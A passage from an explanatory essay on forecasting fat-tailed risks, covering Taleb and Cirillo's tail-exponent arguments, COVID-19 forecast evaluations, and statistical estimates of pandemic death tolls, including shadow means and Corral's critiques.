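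A better reason for a margin above 2 is that the exponent is an estimate. Suppose an analyst fits 100 exceedances and finds ξ = 0.4, or α = 2.5. The standard error of ξ is 0.14, and the 95% interval for α runs from about 1.5 to 8, so the true variance could easily be infinite. Cirillo and Taleb both describe the threshold as a conservative heuristic, which is sensible for short records. But applied strictly, it would rule out forecasting McNeil's Danish fire losses, which have estimated exponents between 1.4 and 2, even though reinsurers have to price them.

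### Estimating the mean from the tail exponent

The law of large numbers describes the sample average, but there are other ways to estimate a mean, one of which Taleb recommends in his book. For a Pareto distribution with a known minimum of 1 and exponent α, the mean is α/(α − 1), so the analyst can estimate α by maximum likelihood and put it into the formula. According to Taleb, this "plug-in" estimate "beats the direct observation of the mean", because the exponent carries information about large values that have not yet occurred.

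The gain can be enormous. The standard error of the estimated exponent is about α/√n, which makes the relative error of the plug-in mean about

1 / ((α − 1)·√n)

The relative error of the plug-in estimate of the mean shrinks as n^(−1/2) even when the variance is infinite. For α = 1.5, the plug-in estimate requires 400 observations to reach a relative error of 10%, while the sample average requires around 3,000 for similar accuracy. For α = 1.13, the plug-in estimate requires about 5,900 observations and the sample average tens of billions. Slow convergence of the sample average therefore does not by itself show that a finite mean is unforecastable when the variance is infinite.

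The calculation assumes, however, that every observation follows an exact Pareto distribution. In real data only the values above a high threshold come close, so the relevant sample size is the number of those values, and the analyst must also assume that the power law holds far beyond the largest of them. The formula is very unstable when α is near 1. With 100 observations and a true exponent of 1.13, the estimated exponent has about a one in ten chance of being 1 or less, in which case the estimated mean is infinite. Where no estimator is reliable, Taleb advises "Better stay home", meaning that one should avoid the exposure unless something caps the possible loss.

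The plug-in method also shows how much the argument relies on its last premise, that tail properties are easier to learn than the mean. Taleb and colleagues call these properties "remarkably stable" and note that estimates of the tail exponent have thin-tailed errors. Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, likewise argue that threshold stability allows reliable predictions deep into the tail. The premise holds when the mean is estimated by the sample average, but the Danish fires and the 1987 crash show that an exponent estimated from a few dozen exceedances can still leave extreme quantiles uncertain by a large factor.

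### Medians and other quantiles

Suppose a quantity follows a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and α = 0.617. The mean is infinite, so by the argument above the quantity is "simply not forecastable". Its median is 2^(1/0.617), or about 3.08. The relative standard error of the sample median is

1 / (α·√n)

With 100 observations, the error in the sample median is 16%, and the sample median will fall between about 2.3 and 4.4 in 95% of samples. Four times as much data halves the error, just as it would for a thin tail. The law of large numbers applies because the median depends only on the share of observations below a given value. That share lies between 0 and 1, so it has a finite mean however fat the tail is.

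By Gneiting's standard this is a point forecast, since it specifies which feature is being reported. When α is 1 or less, however, every forecast has infinite expected absolute error, so minimising that error cannot single out the median. Gneiting's results show that a score for the median can instead compare g(forecast) with g(outcome) for any increasing function g. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) treats ordinary absolute error as the special case in which g leaves the values unchanged. If g is the logarithm, the median's expected error is finite, so one can compare forecasters in the normal way.

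Taleb and colleagues partly concede the point. They suggest looking at quantities other than the mean, such as the tail exponent, and acknowledge that a forecaster may be able to forecast the survival function. In a caption, they write, "You need to forecast things other than the mean." That is hard to reconcile with their paper's opening claim that forecasting single variables in fat-tailed domains violates "both common sense and probability theory".

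Their stronger reply is that few risk managers need the median. In the example, half of all events exceed 3.08, but one in a hundred exceeds about 1,740, and the median would barely change if that figure were ten times larger. High quantiles are more useful but harder to estimate. With the same 100 observations and an exact Pareto tail, misestimating α by one standard error changes the estimated 99% quantile by a factor of about two. A hospital could use the median to plan for a typical outbreak, but planning for the worst outbreak in a century requires a high quantile and an estimate of its uncertainty.

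### The dispute over COVID-19 forecasts

The argument took its present form in a debate about the pandemic. In June 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters published two posts arguing that COVID-19 forecasting had failed, one by Taleb and one by Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020). According to the organisers' account, *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis thought policymakers needed forecasts and had received unreliable ones, while Taleb objected in principle to basing decisions on single-valued forecasts of a fat-tailed process.

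Ioannidis and colleagues collected examples of large forecasting errors. New York's governor had warned that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April, 18,569 patients were in hospital. One model's forecast of Tennessee's peak need fell from 15,500 beds to 1,232. Another model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. At the beginning of June, eight models forecast American deaths for a single week about three weeks later. Their central forecasts ranged from 2,419 to 11,190, and their 95% intervals together stretched from fewer than 100 deaths to more than 16,000.

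Most of the causes that Ioannidis and colleagues list have nothing to do with fat tails. Early data exaggerated how deadly the virus was, and many models assumed that everyone was equally likely to infect everyone else. Some modellers did not disclose their methods or may have adjusted their assumptions to fit prevailing opinion. Ioannidis and colleagues propose better data, open code and teams with more varied expertise. They offer a remedy for every cause except one, which they call "inherently impossible to fix". When a model contains exponentiated variables, small errors can produce very large ones. Taleb and colleagues use the same mechanism to derive a power law from uncertain growth rates.

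The examples are weaker evidence than they look. Ioannidis and colleagues selected them from news coverage because they had gone wrong, so they don't show how forecasts performed on average. The New York figure was the upper end of what officials feared, and upper bounds are supposed to be too high most of the time. Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, describes a similar mistake by a columnist who criticised the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson by comparing the upper bounds of his past forecasts with actual deaths.

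Forecasts can also change what people do. Taleb and colleagues cite a warning by Anthony Fauci, then the leading US government expert on infectious diseases, that infections could reach 100,000 a day. They argue that this described what might happen without action, so nobody should judge it by how many infections followed. That is fair, but it makes such a warning difficult to test.

Ioannidis and colleagues accepted that governments could act on extreme forecasts at the start of an outbreak, when little was known, but wanted them to abandon implausible ones as evidence accumulated. They wrote that acting on extreme value theory alone would have been sensible in 1890, before scientists could identify a pathogen and measure how deadly it was. They also accused Cirillo and Taleb of selection bias in their data on past pandemics. Taleb and colleagues replied that the size of a pandemic may change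 as people learn about it, but that "the tail properties will remain invariant".

Gelman criticized both sides. Ioannidis had estimated in April that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die that season, which proved much too low, and the later post did not mention this estimate. Gelman also thought it unfair to judge all epidemic models by the flaws of one prominent American model. But he agreed with Taleb on the main question, writing that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard." A commenter on the post objected that the influential forecasts had included ranges, and that Taleb had given no example of one without a range.

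### Forecasting an epidemic that is under way

A systematic test had begun by the time Gelman wrote. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, run by a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collected forecasts each week before the outcomes were known. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models with a simple baseline whose central forecast was that next week's deaths would equal last week's. The models predicted weekly deaths in American states and territories over 79 weeks, up to October 2021.

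An ensemble of all eligible forecasts performed best. For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the absolute error of its point forecasts was 34% lower than the baseline's. Its score on a measure that also penalises forecast intervals for being too wide or missing the outcome was 39% lower than the baseline's. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. Ten of the 28 individual models, including the baseline itself, did no better than the baseline, and most of the 28 gave intervals that were too narrow.

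Across all teams, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. The baseline's error nearly doubled, however, and the number of models that beat it rose from 11 at one week to 19 at four weeks. Only two teams made forecasts 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. Most of the increase in error came from outcomes above the forecast range. Cramer and colleagues conclude that the models underestimated the chance that deaths would rise.

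The models showed the same weakness at short horizons when conditions changed. They tended to forecast too few deaths while a wave was growing and too many while it was receding. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

Infections were harder to forecast than deaths, which follow them by several weeks. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the forecasts' 95% intervals. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two thirds of case models did worse than assuming no change. Ensembles did best in the first study but had no consistent advantage in the second. For deaths, *A retrospective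 assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* found that the best models were quite accurate but that most modellers were overconfident.

These results show that point forecasts of a pandemic can be useful. A hospital deciding how many staff it needs in two weeks would have done better with the ensemble's forecast than by assuming no change. Such forecasts are possible because they are conditional on the current state of the epidemic. Many people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected, and the number of new infections depends on a growth rate that recent data help to estimate.

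In Taleb and colleagues' growth model, the tail of an epidemic's size distribution gets fatter as the forecast horizon lengthens. If the weekly growth rate is constant but unknown, and follows an exponential distribution with rate parameter λ, the size after t weeks has a tail exponent of λ/t. If λ is 20, the average growth rate is 5% a week, and the exponent is 5 at four weeks, 2 at ten weeks and 1 at twenty weeks, when the mean becomes infinite. An epidemic can therefore be forecastable a month ahead but not by the end of the year. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, so the model exaggerates the long-run danger. That may be why the Hub's errors at 20 weeks were only a few times larger than at one week.

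The claim that tail properties do not change is therefore plausible for pandemics as a class, but not for every forecast about a particular pandemic. Information about who is infected today changes the distribution of next week's deaths, including its tail. But the Hub's record is not evidence of how many people the next pandemic will kill, because all of its forecasts began after COVID-19 had started to spread.

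### Cumulative forecasts of extreme events

Cirillo's advice seems to conflict with section 2.8.4 of the same review, where Konstantinos Nikolopoulos proposes forecasting the extremes themselves. Nikolopoulos writes that no method is likely to give the exact date of the next extreme event, but a method can provide "a satisfactory cumulative forecast over a long period of time". Such a forecast could guide building codes in earthquake zones or stocks of medical supplies for epidemics.

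In *We need to talk about intermittent demand forecasting*, Nikolopoulos (2020) suggests forecasting market crashes, earthquakes and epidemics with methods used for spare-parts demand, as a simpler alternative to fitting a generalised Pareto distribution. Like the threshold method of extreme value theory, this approach begins by separating values above a high threshold from the rest. The result is a series of mostly zeros with occasional large values, which resembles the demand for spare parts in a warehouse. Forecasters of spare parts have long used a method that John Croston published in 1972. It smooths the sizes of past orders and the intervals between them separately, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed interval to estimate average demand per period.

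Nikolopoulos tested the idea on more than 10,500 daily returns of the NASDAQ share index from 1971 to 2014, keeping only the days with losses above 4%. The simplest method predicts that the next period will repeat the last one. For forecasts covering ten trading days, its mean absolute error fell from over 0.05 with daily data to about 0.037 with returns summed over two-day blocks, and was lowest with ten-day blocks. For forecasts covering two years, another method kept improving as the blocks grew longer, up to the longest tested.

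This is weak evidence that the method can forecast extremes. Nikolopoulos did not compare it with extreme value theory or claim that it is superior. The error measure is also a problem because absolute error favours the median, which is zero for a series made up mostly of zeros. A forecast of no large losses might therefore have scored well.

Whether the two sections of the review conflict depends on what the cumulative forecast adds up. They do not conflict if it counts events above a threshold, because the number of major earthquakes in a decade, for example, has a finite mean even if the mean damage is infinite. Extreme value theory also uses a Poisson distribution for such counts. The NASDAQ example creates no conflict either, because the tail exponents of financial returns are usually above 2.5, where Cirillo accepts that "forecasting can take place".

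The conflict is real when the forecast is for total losses or deaths and α is 1 or less. Croston's method relies on the average size of past events, which then has no finite value to approach. Forecasting over a longer period does not help either. With thin tails, good and bad years tend to offset each other, so the total becomes easier to predict in relative terms. With α = 0.617, the total over a period ten times as long is typically about 42 times as large, because a longer period gives more chances for one event to exceed all the others combined. Nikolopoulos includes epidemics and pandemics among the applications and does not set a limit on α. Cirillo's objection stands for forecasts of their total death toll, although a health ministry could still use a forecast of how many epidemics to expect.

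## Pandemic deaths and the mean that the data do not show

Cirillo's objection to forecasting pandemic death tolls depends on evidence that their tail exponent α is below 1, which would make the mean infinite. That evidence comes from *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), in which Cirillo and Taleb analyzed 72 epidemics. But a pandemic's death toll cannot exceed the world's population, so the true mean must be finite, and Cirillo and Taleb propose a way to calculate it in the same paper. Most of their estimate comes from pandemics deadlier than any on record.

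### Seventy-two epidemics

The data run from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19 and include only events with more than 1,000 deaths. Where sources disagree about a toll, Cirillo and Taleb use the midpoint of the range. For example, estimates for the Plague of Justinian range from 25 million to 100 million deaths, so the analysis uses 62.5 million.

The median toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for 39% of the deaths on the list. Together with the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu of 1918–20, it accounts for 74%. Cirillo and Taleb plotted the largest toll as a share of the running total. If the mean is finite, this share must eventually fall towards zero as events accumulate, but over 72 events it did not.

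They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 25 of 72 events (34.7%) with tolls above 200,000. They estimated the shape parameter ξ at 1.62 (standard error 0.52) and the scale at 1.17 million (standard error 0.54 million). A shape of 1.62 corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.62, so the fitted distribution has an infinite mean. COVID-19 is not among the 25 because the list dates from April 2020, when its estimated toll was 133,500.

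### A limit that the data do not reveal

The upper limit on a pandemic's toll is the world population, about 7.7 billion in 2020, and the largest recorded toll is less than 2% of that. Over the range of the data, a tail that ends at 7.7 billion looks the same as one with no limit. Cirillo and Taleb therefore call the mean "apparently" infinite.

They had met the same problem in 2016 with deaths in war and with banks' operational losses, the only other data they know of that behave as erratically. War deaths also have the world population as their limit, and the historical figures are similarly unreliable. For both wars and pandemics, Cirillo and Taleb convert each toll Y into a "dual" value Z that has no upper limit:

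Z = L − H·ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

Here L is the lowest toll considered and H is the world population. The conversion hardly changes any recorded toll; for example, the Black Death's 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million. But it turns a toll of half the world population into 5.3 billion, a toll of 99% into about 35 billion, and a toll of 100% into infinity.

The generalised Pareto distribution can then describe Z without contradiction, and reversing the conversion gives a distribution for Y that stops at H. Cirillo and Taleb call the mean of that distribution the shadow mean, because it is not visible in the data. If L is the 200,000 threshold and w is the excess of Z over it, then

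mean of Y = L + [(H − L)/H] · ∫ (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ) · e^(−w/H) dw, from w = 0 to infinity

The first factor in the integral is the survival function of the excesses. On its own it would give an infinite result when ξ is 1 or more. The second factor comes from the conversion. It stays close to 1 as long as w is small compared with the world population, then falls fast enough to make the integral finite. Working out the integral gives Cirillo and Taleb's formula:

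mean of Y = L + (H − L) · e^s · s^α · Γ(1 − α, s), where s = ασ/H

The last factor is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(−α)·e^(−t) from s to infinity.

### Recalculating the shadow mean

With α = 0.617, σ = 1.17 million and H = 7.7 billion, s is about 0.000094, s^α is 0.00327 and the gamma function is 2.25. Multiplying the last two values by H and adding the threshold of 200,000 deaths gives a mean of about 57 million deaths for pandemics above that threshold.

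Cirillo and Taleb give 20.1 million for the mean of tolls above 200,000, compared with an average of 13.9 million for the 25 recorded tolls. The formula for this mean requires the scale of the excesses, which is 1.17 million, but they appear to have used a smaller one. To describe the tail as a share of all 72 events, they multiply the fitted scale by (25/72)^ξ, or 0.18, which reduces it to 0.21 million. With that scale, the formula gives 20.2 million, almost exactly their result.

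The recorded tolls support a scale of 1.17 million rather than 0.21 million. The fitted distribution has a median of 1.7 million deaths with the larger scale and 0.47 million with the smaller one. The median of the 25 recorded tolls is 1.5 million.

The same slip seems to affect the mean for all events with more than 1,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb weight their tail mean of 20.1 million by 34.7%, combine it with the average of the smaller events, and get 7 million. With a tail mean of 57 million, the same calculation gives about 20 million. They thus seem to have applied the 34.7% twice, first in the tail mean and again in the overall mean. Correcting this strengthens their claim that the sample average understates the risk, since 57 million is four times the average of the recorded tolls and 20.1 million is only about one and a half times that average.

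The corrected figure is still very uncertain. The table shows how it changes when ξ moves by one standard error in either direction and the scale stays at 1.17 million. All figures are in millions of deaths, for pandemics that kill more than 200,000 people.

| | ξ = 1.10 | ξ = 1.62 | ξ = 2.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Exceeded by one in ten | 13 | 30 | 75 |
| Exceeded by one in 100 | 167 | 1,160 | 5,720 |
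| Shadow mean | 14 | 57 | 147 |

Keeping the scale fixed exaggerates the spread somewhat, as it did in the insurer's example. Even so, the data determine the median fairly well but hardly constrain the mean. The level that one pandemic in 100 exceeds is even more uncertain, which weakens the argument that a forecaster should give up on the mean and study the tail.

The central estimate of 57 million also depends mostly on events outside the record. Under the fitted distribution, about 88% of the estimate comes from pandemics deadlier than the Black Death, including 46% from pandemics that kill more than half of humanity. The estimate also depends on the upper limit H. If some other mechanism stopped every pandemic at a tenth of the world population, the formula would give about 22.5 million. Chen and Wang described this problem, in which an upper limit guarantees a finite mean but also largely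 determines it.

### Noise, missing events and sampling error

Cirillo and Taleb checked whether errors in the historical figures could explain the high value of ξ. They made 10,000 copies of the data in which each toll varied at random by up to 20% in either direction. The estimates of ξ averaged 1.62, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and were always above 1. Another 10,000 copies, each leaving out one to seven randomly chosen events, also pointed to an infinite mean.

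An error of 20% is small for these data. Estimates of deaths from the Spanish flu run from 17 million to 100 million, or 71% either side of the midpoint. It is more reassuring that Cirillo and Taleb reached the same conclusion both with all the lowest estimates and with all the highest. They also report that it holds when they express each toll as a share of the world population at the time. Scaled to today's population, the Antonine Plague, which killed about 7.5 million people in the second century, would be equivalent to 283 million deaths, and the Black Death to 2.7 billion.

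None of these checks measures sampling error, which is how much ξ might have differed if chance had produced a different set of pandemics. Leaving out seven of the 72 events removes, on average, only two or three of the 25 that determine ξ, and every copy uses the same historical record. The standard error of 0.52 does measure it, and is five times the spread in the noise test. The estimate is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, so the data are compatible with a finite mean even without a limit on deaths. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might show the mean to be finite. They add that the variance would still be infinite and the sample average unreliable. This is better supported, because the estimate is 2.2 standard errors above 0.5.

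Taleb and colleagues later offered another check in reply to Ioannidis and colleagues, who had accused them of selection bias. They drew nine random subsamples of 30 events from the 72 and estimated α for each by fitting a straight line to the survival function on logarithmic scales. The slopes were similar. But any two subsamples share about 12 events on average, and each contains only about ten tolls above 200,000, so the similar slopes are weak evidence about how a different set of pandemics would look.

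Ioannidis and colleagues argued that history must contain tens of millions of outbreaks with only a few deaths, which the data leave out. Taleb and colleagues replied that extreme value theory deliberately studies extremes, and that their subject was pandemics with more than 1,000 deaths. This is a good answer for the shape of the tail, because a fit to tolls above 200,000 does not include small outbreaks. But the missing outbreaks do affect the probability that a new outbreak will become a catastrophe, and counting tens of millions of them would make that probability tiny.

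It is hard to believe Taleb and colleagues' further claim that the data probably include most events with more than 1,000 deaths, "if not all". Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, points out that the list has only one event, the Black Death, between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the year 1485. It has eleven events since 2008. Corral also found that the list omits ten epidemics in Spain alone, between 1283 and 1800, that reportedly killed more than 10,000 people each.

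The list has gaps even among large epidemics, since twelve of its 25 tolls above 200,000 come from epidemics that began after 1800. Chroniclers were far more likely to record the Black Death than an epidemic that killed 300,000 people somewhere in medieval Asia. If many such epidemics are missing, the list overstates the share of major epidemics that became as deadly as the worst ones. Leaving out events at random cannot correct this bias, as Corral notes, because every shortened list has it too.

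### A lognormal fits as well

Corral also questioned whether the tail follows a power law. A lognormal distribution truncated below 1,000 deaths fitted all 72 tolls well, while a pure power law was acceptable only above about 33,000 deaths, which left 43 events. When Corral compared the two directly, the power law was adequate for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 360,000 deaths, but the lognormal fitted significantly better once smaller events were included.

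A power law fits the largest events well, but it also fits the largest values in data simulated from the fitted lognormal, so the fit does not show which distribution is correct. In Corral's simulations, the power law was acceptable for the 23 largest values on average, with a range from 3 to 68. The simulated data also reproduced the two main graphs that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of a fat tail. In one, the largest toll was still a substantial share of the total after 72 events, even though a lognormal has a finite mean. In the other, the mean excess rose as it does for the real data.

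Corral's other argument is that the estimate of α rises with the threshold. It was 0.34 above 33,000 deaths and 0.45 above 360,000, and it exceeded 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal would produce this pattern, since its tail gets steeper further out. The generalised Pareto distribution that Cirillo and Taleb fitted, which has an exponent of 0.62, would also produce a rise, but only towards 0.62. This is because Corral used the equivalent of Hill's estimator, which assumes an exact power law from the threshold upwards, whereas the generalised Pareto approaches that slope gradually. The estimates above 1 are in principle stronger evidence, but they depend on very few events. Only three tolls exceed 30 million deaths, and Hill's estimator for them gives 1.03 with a standard error of about 0.6.

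Corral also gives theoretical reasons to expect a fat tail. In a simple model where each infected person infects others at random, the outcome depends on the average number of people each one infects. If that average is below 1, outbreaks die out quickly. If it is above 1, they either die out by chance or grow without limit. At exactly 1, the total number of infections has a power-law tail with α = 1/2. Real epidemics may move towards that value, because people take precautions as deaths mount and relax them as deaths fall. The model is very crude, though, and allowing for people who infect unusually many others can raise α.

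The choice between a lognormal and a power law matters less to a risk manager than one might expect from the argument over it. Corral's lognormal has a finite mean, but with no limit on deaths it gives an average of 109 million for epidemics that have already killed a million people. Corral considers that figure exaggerated. Cirillo and Taleb's fitted power law, with the world population as its limit, gives about 90 million. The 18 recorded epidemics that killed at least a million people killed 19 million on average. Taleb's earlier warning against taking comfort from a high-variance lognormal applies here, and Corral also stresses that the risks can be enormous.

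### Other cut-offs, other means

Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, examines the shadow mean. Corral corrects a misprint in the journal version of Cirillo and Taleb's paper, and the resulting formula agrees with the one above. Corral mainly objects that nothing about epidemics justifies the logarithmic conversion from Y to Z. Many other conversions also leave ordinary tolls almost unchanged and send the world population to infinity, but each leads to a different mean.

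Corral calculated the mean of death tolls above 200,000 for several alternatives. All of them assume a world population of 8 billion and an underlying power law that starts at 200,000 with α = 0.62. Some apply the logarithmic conversion to the toll raised to a power k.

| Assumption about the largest tolls | Mean toll (millions) |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's conversion | 26.5 |
| The same with k = 0.5 | 20.7 |
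| The same with k = 0.25 | 11.7 |
| The same with k = 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Power law that stops abruptly at the world population | 18.3 |
| Power law with exponential decline, scale of 8 billion | 16.3 |
| Power law with exponential decline, scale of 80 million | 2.7 |
| Average of the recorded tolls | 14.0 |

The first figure is lower than the 57 million calculated above because a pure power law starting at 200,000 implies smaller tolls than the fitted distribution does. The power law's median is about 0.6 million, compared with 1.5 million in the data.

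Some rows are weaker evidence than others. With k = 0.1, the conversion would multiply the Black Death's toll at least fivefold. It therefore changes the tail well within the range of the data, and the record can provide evidence against it. With k = 0.5, the toll changes by about 15%. The most useful comparison is between Cirillo and Taleb's conversion and the power law that stops abruptly, because the data are not enough to distinguish them. With the fitted scale of 1.17 million, an abrupt stop lowers the mean from 57 million to about 39 million. This difference is substantial, but smaller than the effect of moving ξ by one standard error.

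The abrupt stop gives the lower mean, which is odd because Cirillo and Taleb's conversion was meant to taper the tail smoothly. Corral traces the difference to the probability that an unlimited power law would assign to tolls above the world population. The abrupt version spreads that probability over all the possible tolls in proportion to their original probabilities. Cirillo and Taleb's conversion moves it to tolls just below the world population, so the probability density there rises without limit. This makes pandemics that kill nearly everyone more likely than slightly smaller ones, which Corral calls "unphysical".

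Corral would replace the conversion with finite-size scaling, a method from statistical physics for measuring how the size of a system limits the events within it. Researchers would record where each death occurred, compare the distributions of death tolls in regions of different sizes, and measure how the toll at which the power law breaks down grows with the size of the region. In simple models of spreading, an outbreak reaches only a small part of the population, so the effective limit may be far below the number of people alive. No historical data set has the necessary detail, and Corral does not estimate the limit.

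The data cannot show which cut-off is right, because most of the distributions Corral compared are almost identical up to a billion deaths, and a sample of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including any above that level. Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless because the answer depends more on the chosen model than on the data. This supports Cirillo's advice against forecasting the mean more strongly than Cirillo and Taleb's own calculation does. It also changes the reason for the advice, since the mean exists but 72 epidemics provide almost no information about the events that determine it.

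### Epidemics since 1600

A larger data set gives a similar tail. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled 395 epidemics that began between 1600 and 1945, with known death tolls for 182. They left out later epidemics, and any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so that the data would reflect how diseases spread without such measures.

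Marani and colleagues studied the intensity of epidemics rather than total deaths. Intensity is the number of deaths divided by the world population and by the duration in years. The Spanish flu had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year. Intensity has no upper limit, because an epidemic can in principle kill any share of the population in an arbitrarily short time. They chose it partly because this spared them from making assumptions about death tolls close to the world population. But intensity alone does not give a death toll, so this approach answers a different question from the one about total deaths.

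They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 151 epidemics above a low threshold and estimated ξ at 1.40, which corresponds to α = 0.71. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.2, which puts the estimate two standard errors above 1. This is stronger evidence of an apparently infinite mean than Cirillo and Taleb's 25 death tolls provide, although it concerns a different quantity.

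Marani and colleagues kept this distribution fixed but let the frequency of epidemics change over time, because the number per year had varied ninefold. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu occurs about once in 877 years at the rate observed from 2000 to 2019, and once in 181 years at the rate around 1918. For an epidemic as intense as COVID-19, which had killed about 2.5 million people a year by mid-2021, the estimate is once in 129 years. A model of the epidemic in Italy suggested that COVID-19 might have killed up to eight times as many people without lockdowns and other restrictions. They estimate that an epidemic of that intensity has a return period of 523 years, or a 17% probability of occurring in a 100-year lifetime. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider possible in the coming decades, the probability would be 44%.

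These figures incorporate the *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). Marani and colleagues originally put the return period of a Spanish flu at 400 years and the lifetime probability at 38%. The 38% figure still appears in the summary box of the corrected paper.

The reported 95% interval for the Spanish flu's return period, 730 to 1,081 years, comes from varying each historical observation at random by up to 50%. Like Cirillo and Taleb's noise test, it therefore reflects errors in the records but not sampling error. Moving ξ by one standard error in either direction, with the scale unchanged, gives return periods from about 540 to 1,650 years. Applying the fitted distribution to the present assumes that a new epidemic would be as intense as one before antibiotics and modern vaccines.

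Still, a health ministry can use a return period that is accurate to within a factor of two or three, and a return period does not require a finite mean. The Spanish flu lies within the range of the data, while most of the shadow mean comes from death tolls beyond that range.

Computer simulations can account for modern medicine. Modellers draw a pathogen's infectiousness, its deadliness and the speed of the public response from assumed ranges, simulate the epidemic, and repeat this many thousands of times to get a distribution of future deaths. They can then explore how a faster vaccine would change that distribution, which they cannot do by fitting a distribution to past death tolls. But the largest simulated tolls depend on the ranges the modellers chose. In Taleb and colleagues' growth model, for example, the tail exponent follows directly from the assumed uncertainty about the growth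 rate.

### Extrapolating to human extinction

Cirillo and Taleb describe pandemics as a potentially existential risk, and Taleb and colleagues say this follows from the estimate that α is below 1. But any probability of extinction calculated from the fitted curve depends almost entirely on how the curve ends.

With Cirillo and Taleb's conversion and their fitted parameters, a pandemic with more than 200,000 deaths has about a 1 in 800 chance of going on to kill over 99% of humanity. Moving ξ by one standard error changes this to between 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 180. If the same power law stops abruptly at the world population, the chance is about 1 in 49,000. The chance is about 60 times higher with the conversion because it shifts probability to the top of the range, and no observation supports that shift. A lognormal does not avoid the problem, since with Corral's parameters and no upper limit,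 roughly one such pandemic in 1,000 would kill more people than exist.

A fitted curve also leaves out what would have to happen for a disease to kill everyone. It would have to reach isolated communities, kill people of every age and genetic background, and keep spreading as its hosts became scarce. The record contains no information about how likely that is, because every epidemic on the list left most of humanity alive. Some of the deadliest epidemics arose in circumstances that no longer exist in the same form. The smallpox epidemic of 1520 in Mexico, for example, struck a population with no previous exposure to the disease.

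There are also reasons to think the risk is higher than the record implies. Taleb and colleagues argue that global travel has made past intervals between pandemics a poor guide to future ones, and they cite a model by Bar-Yam in which increasing long-range transport eventually makes extinction certain. An engineered pathogen could also combine properties that have not occurred together in nature. As with sabotage of a dyke, an analyst would need separate evidence about that danger, because more data on medieval plague would not help to assess it.

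Taleb and colleagues argue that, when survival is at stake, uncertainty is a reason to act early, and their policy advice does not depend on a particular probability of extinction. They recommend measures that are cheap compared with a pandemic, such as border monitoring, masks and limits on large gatherings. The case for these measures does not depend on the far tail of the distribution. By simple count, one in 72 recorded epidemics that killed 1,000 people went on to kill more than 100 million. Corral, who makes a similar calculation, warns that gaps in the record make even this figure unreliable.

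## The probability of a disaster and the size of its losses

One in 72 recorded epidemics killed more than 100 million people. A count like this can be used to estimate the probability that a death toll will pass a threshold, but not how far past it the toll might go. Taleb argues that forecasters often confuse the probability with the size, and that skill at estimating the probability is of little use for managing fat-tailed risks. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments, replies that nobody can decide which disasters to prepare for without judging how probable they are.

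### Expected loss above a threshold

For a loss X and a threshold K, the exceedance probability P_K is P(X > K), the value of the survival function at K. The expected loss above K, written G_K, is the mean of a quantity that equals X when X exceeds K and zero otherwise. If f is the density of X, then

G_K = ∫ x·f(x) dx, from x = K to infinity

An insurer that paid losses above K in full, and nothing for smaller ones, would have to charge at least G_K to break even.

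For a Pareto distribution, the average of the losses above K is α/(α − 1) times K, as with expected shortfall. Multiplying that average by the probability of such a loss gives

G_K = K · P_K · α/(α − 1), for α > 1

The table applies this to a threshold of €10 million that a loss exceeds with probability 1%.

| Tail exponent α | Multiplier α/(α − 1) | Expected loss above €10 million |
|---|---|---|
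| 3 | 1.5 | €150,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 | €300,000 |
| 1.1 | 11 | €1.1 million |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

A 1% probability is correct in every row, yet the expected loss is seven times as large at α = 1.1 as at α = 3. With a normal distribution, the average loss beyond the level exceeded once in 1,000 times is only about 1.1 times that level, and the ratio approaches 1 further out. The probability times the threshold is therefore a reasonable approximation to the expected loss in the normal case.

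The probability of a disaster and the expected loss can move in opposite directions. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, shows this with a lognormal distribution whose mean is held fixed while σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, increases. When σ rises from 0.5 to 4, the probability of exceeding the mean falls from 40% to 2%, but the share of the mean that comes from values above it rises from 60% to 98%. Taleb compares this to venture capital, where riskier projects succeed less often but pay more when they do.

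### Taleb's case against yes-or-no forecasts

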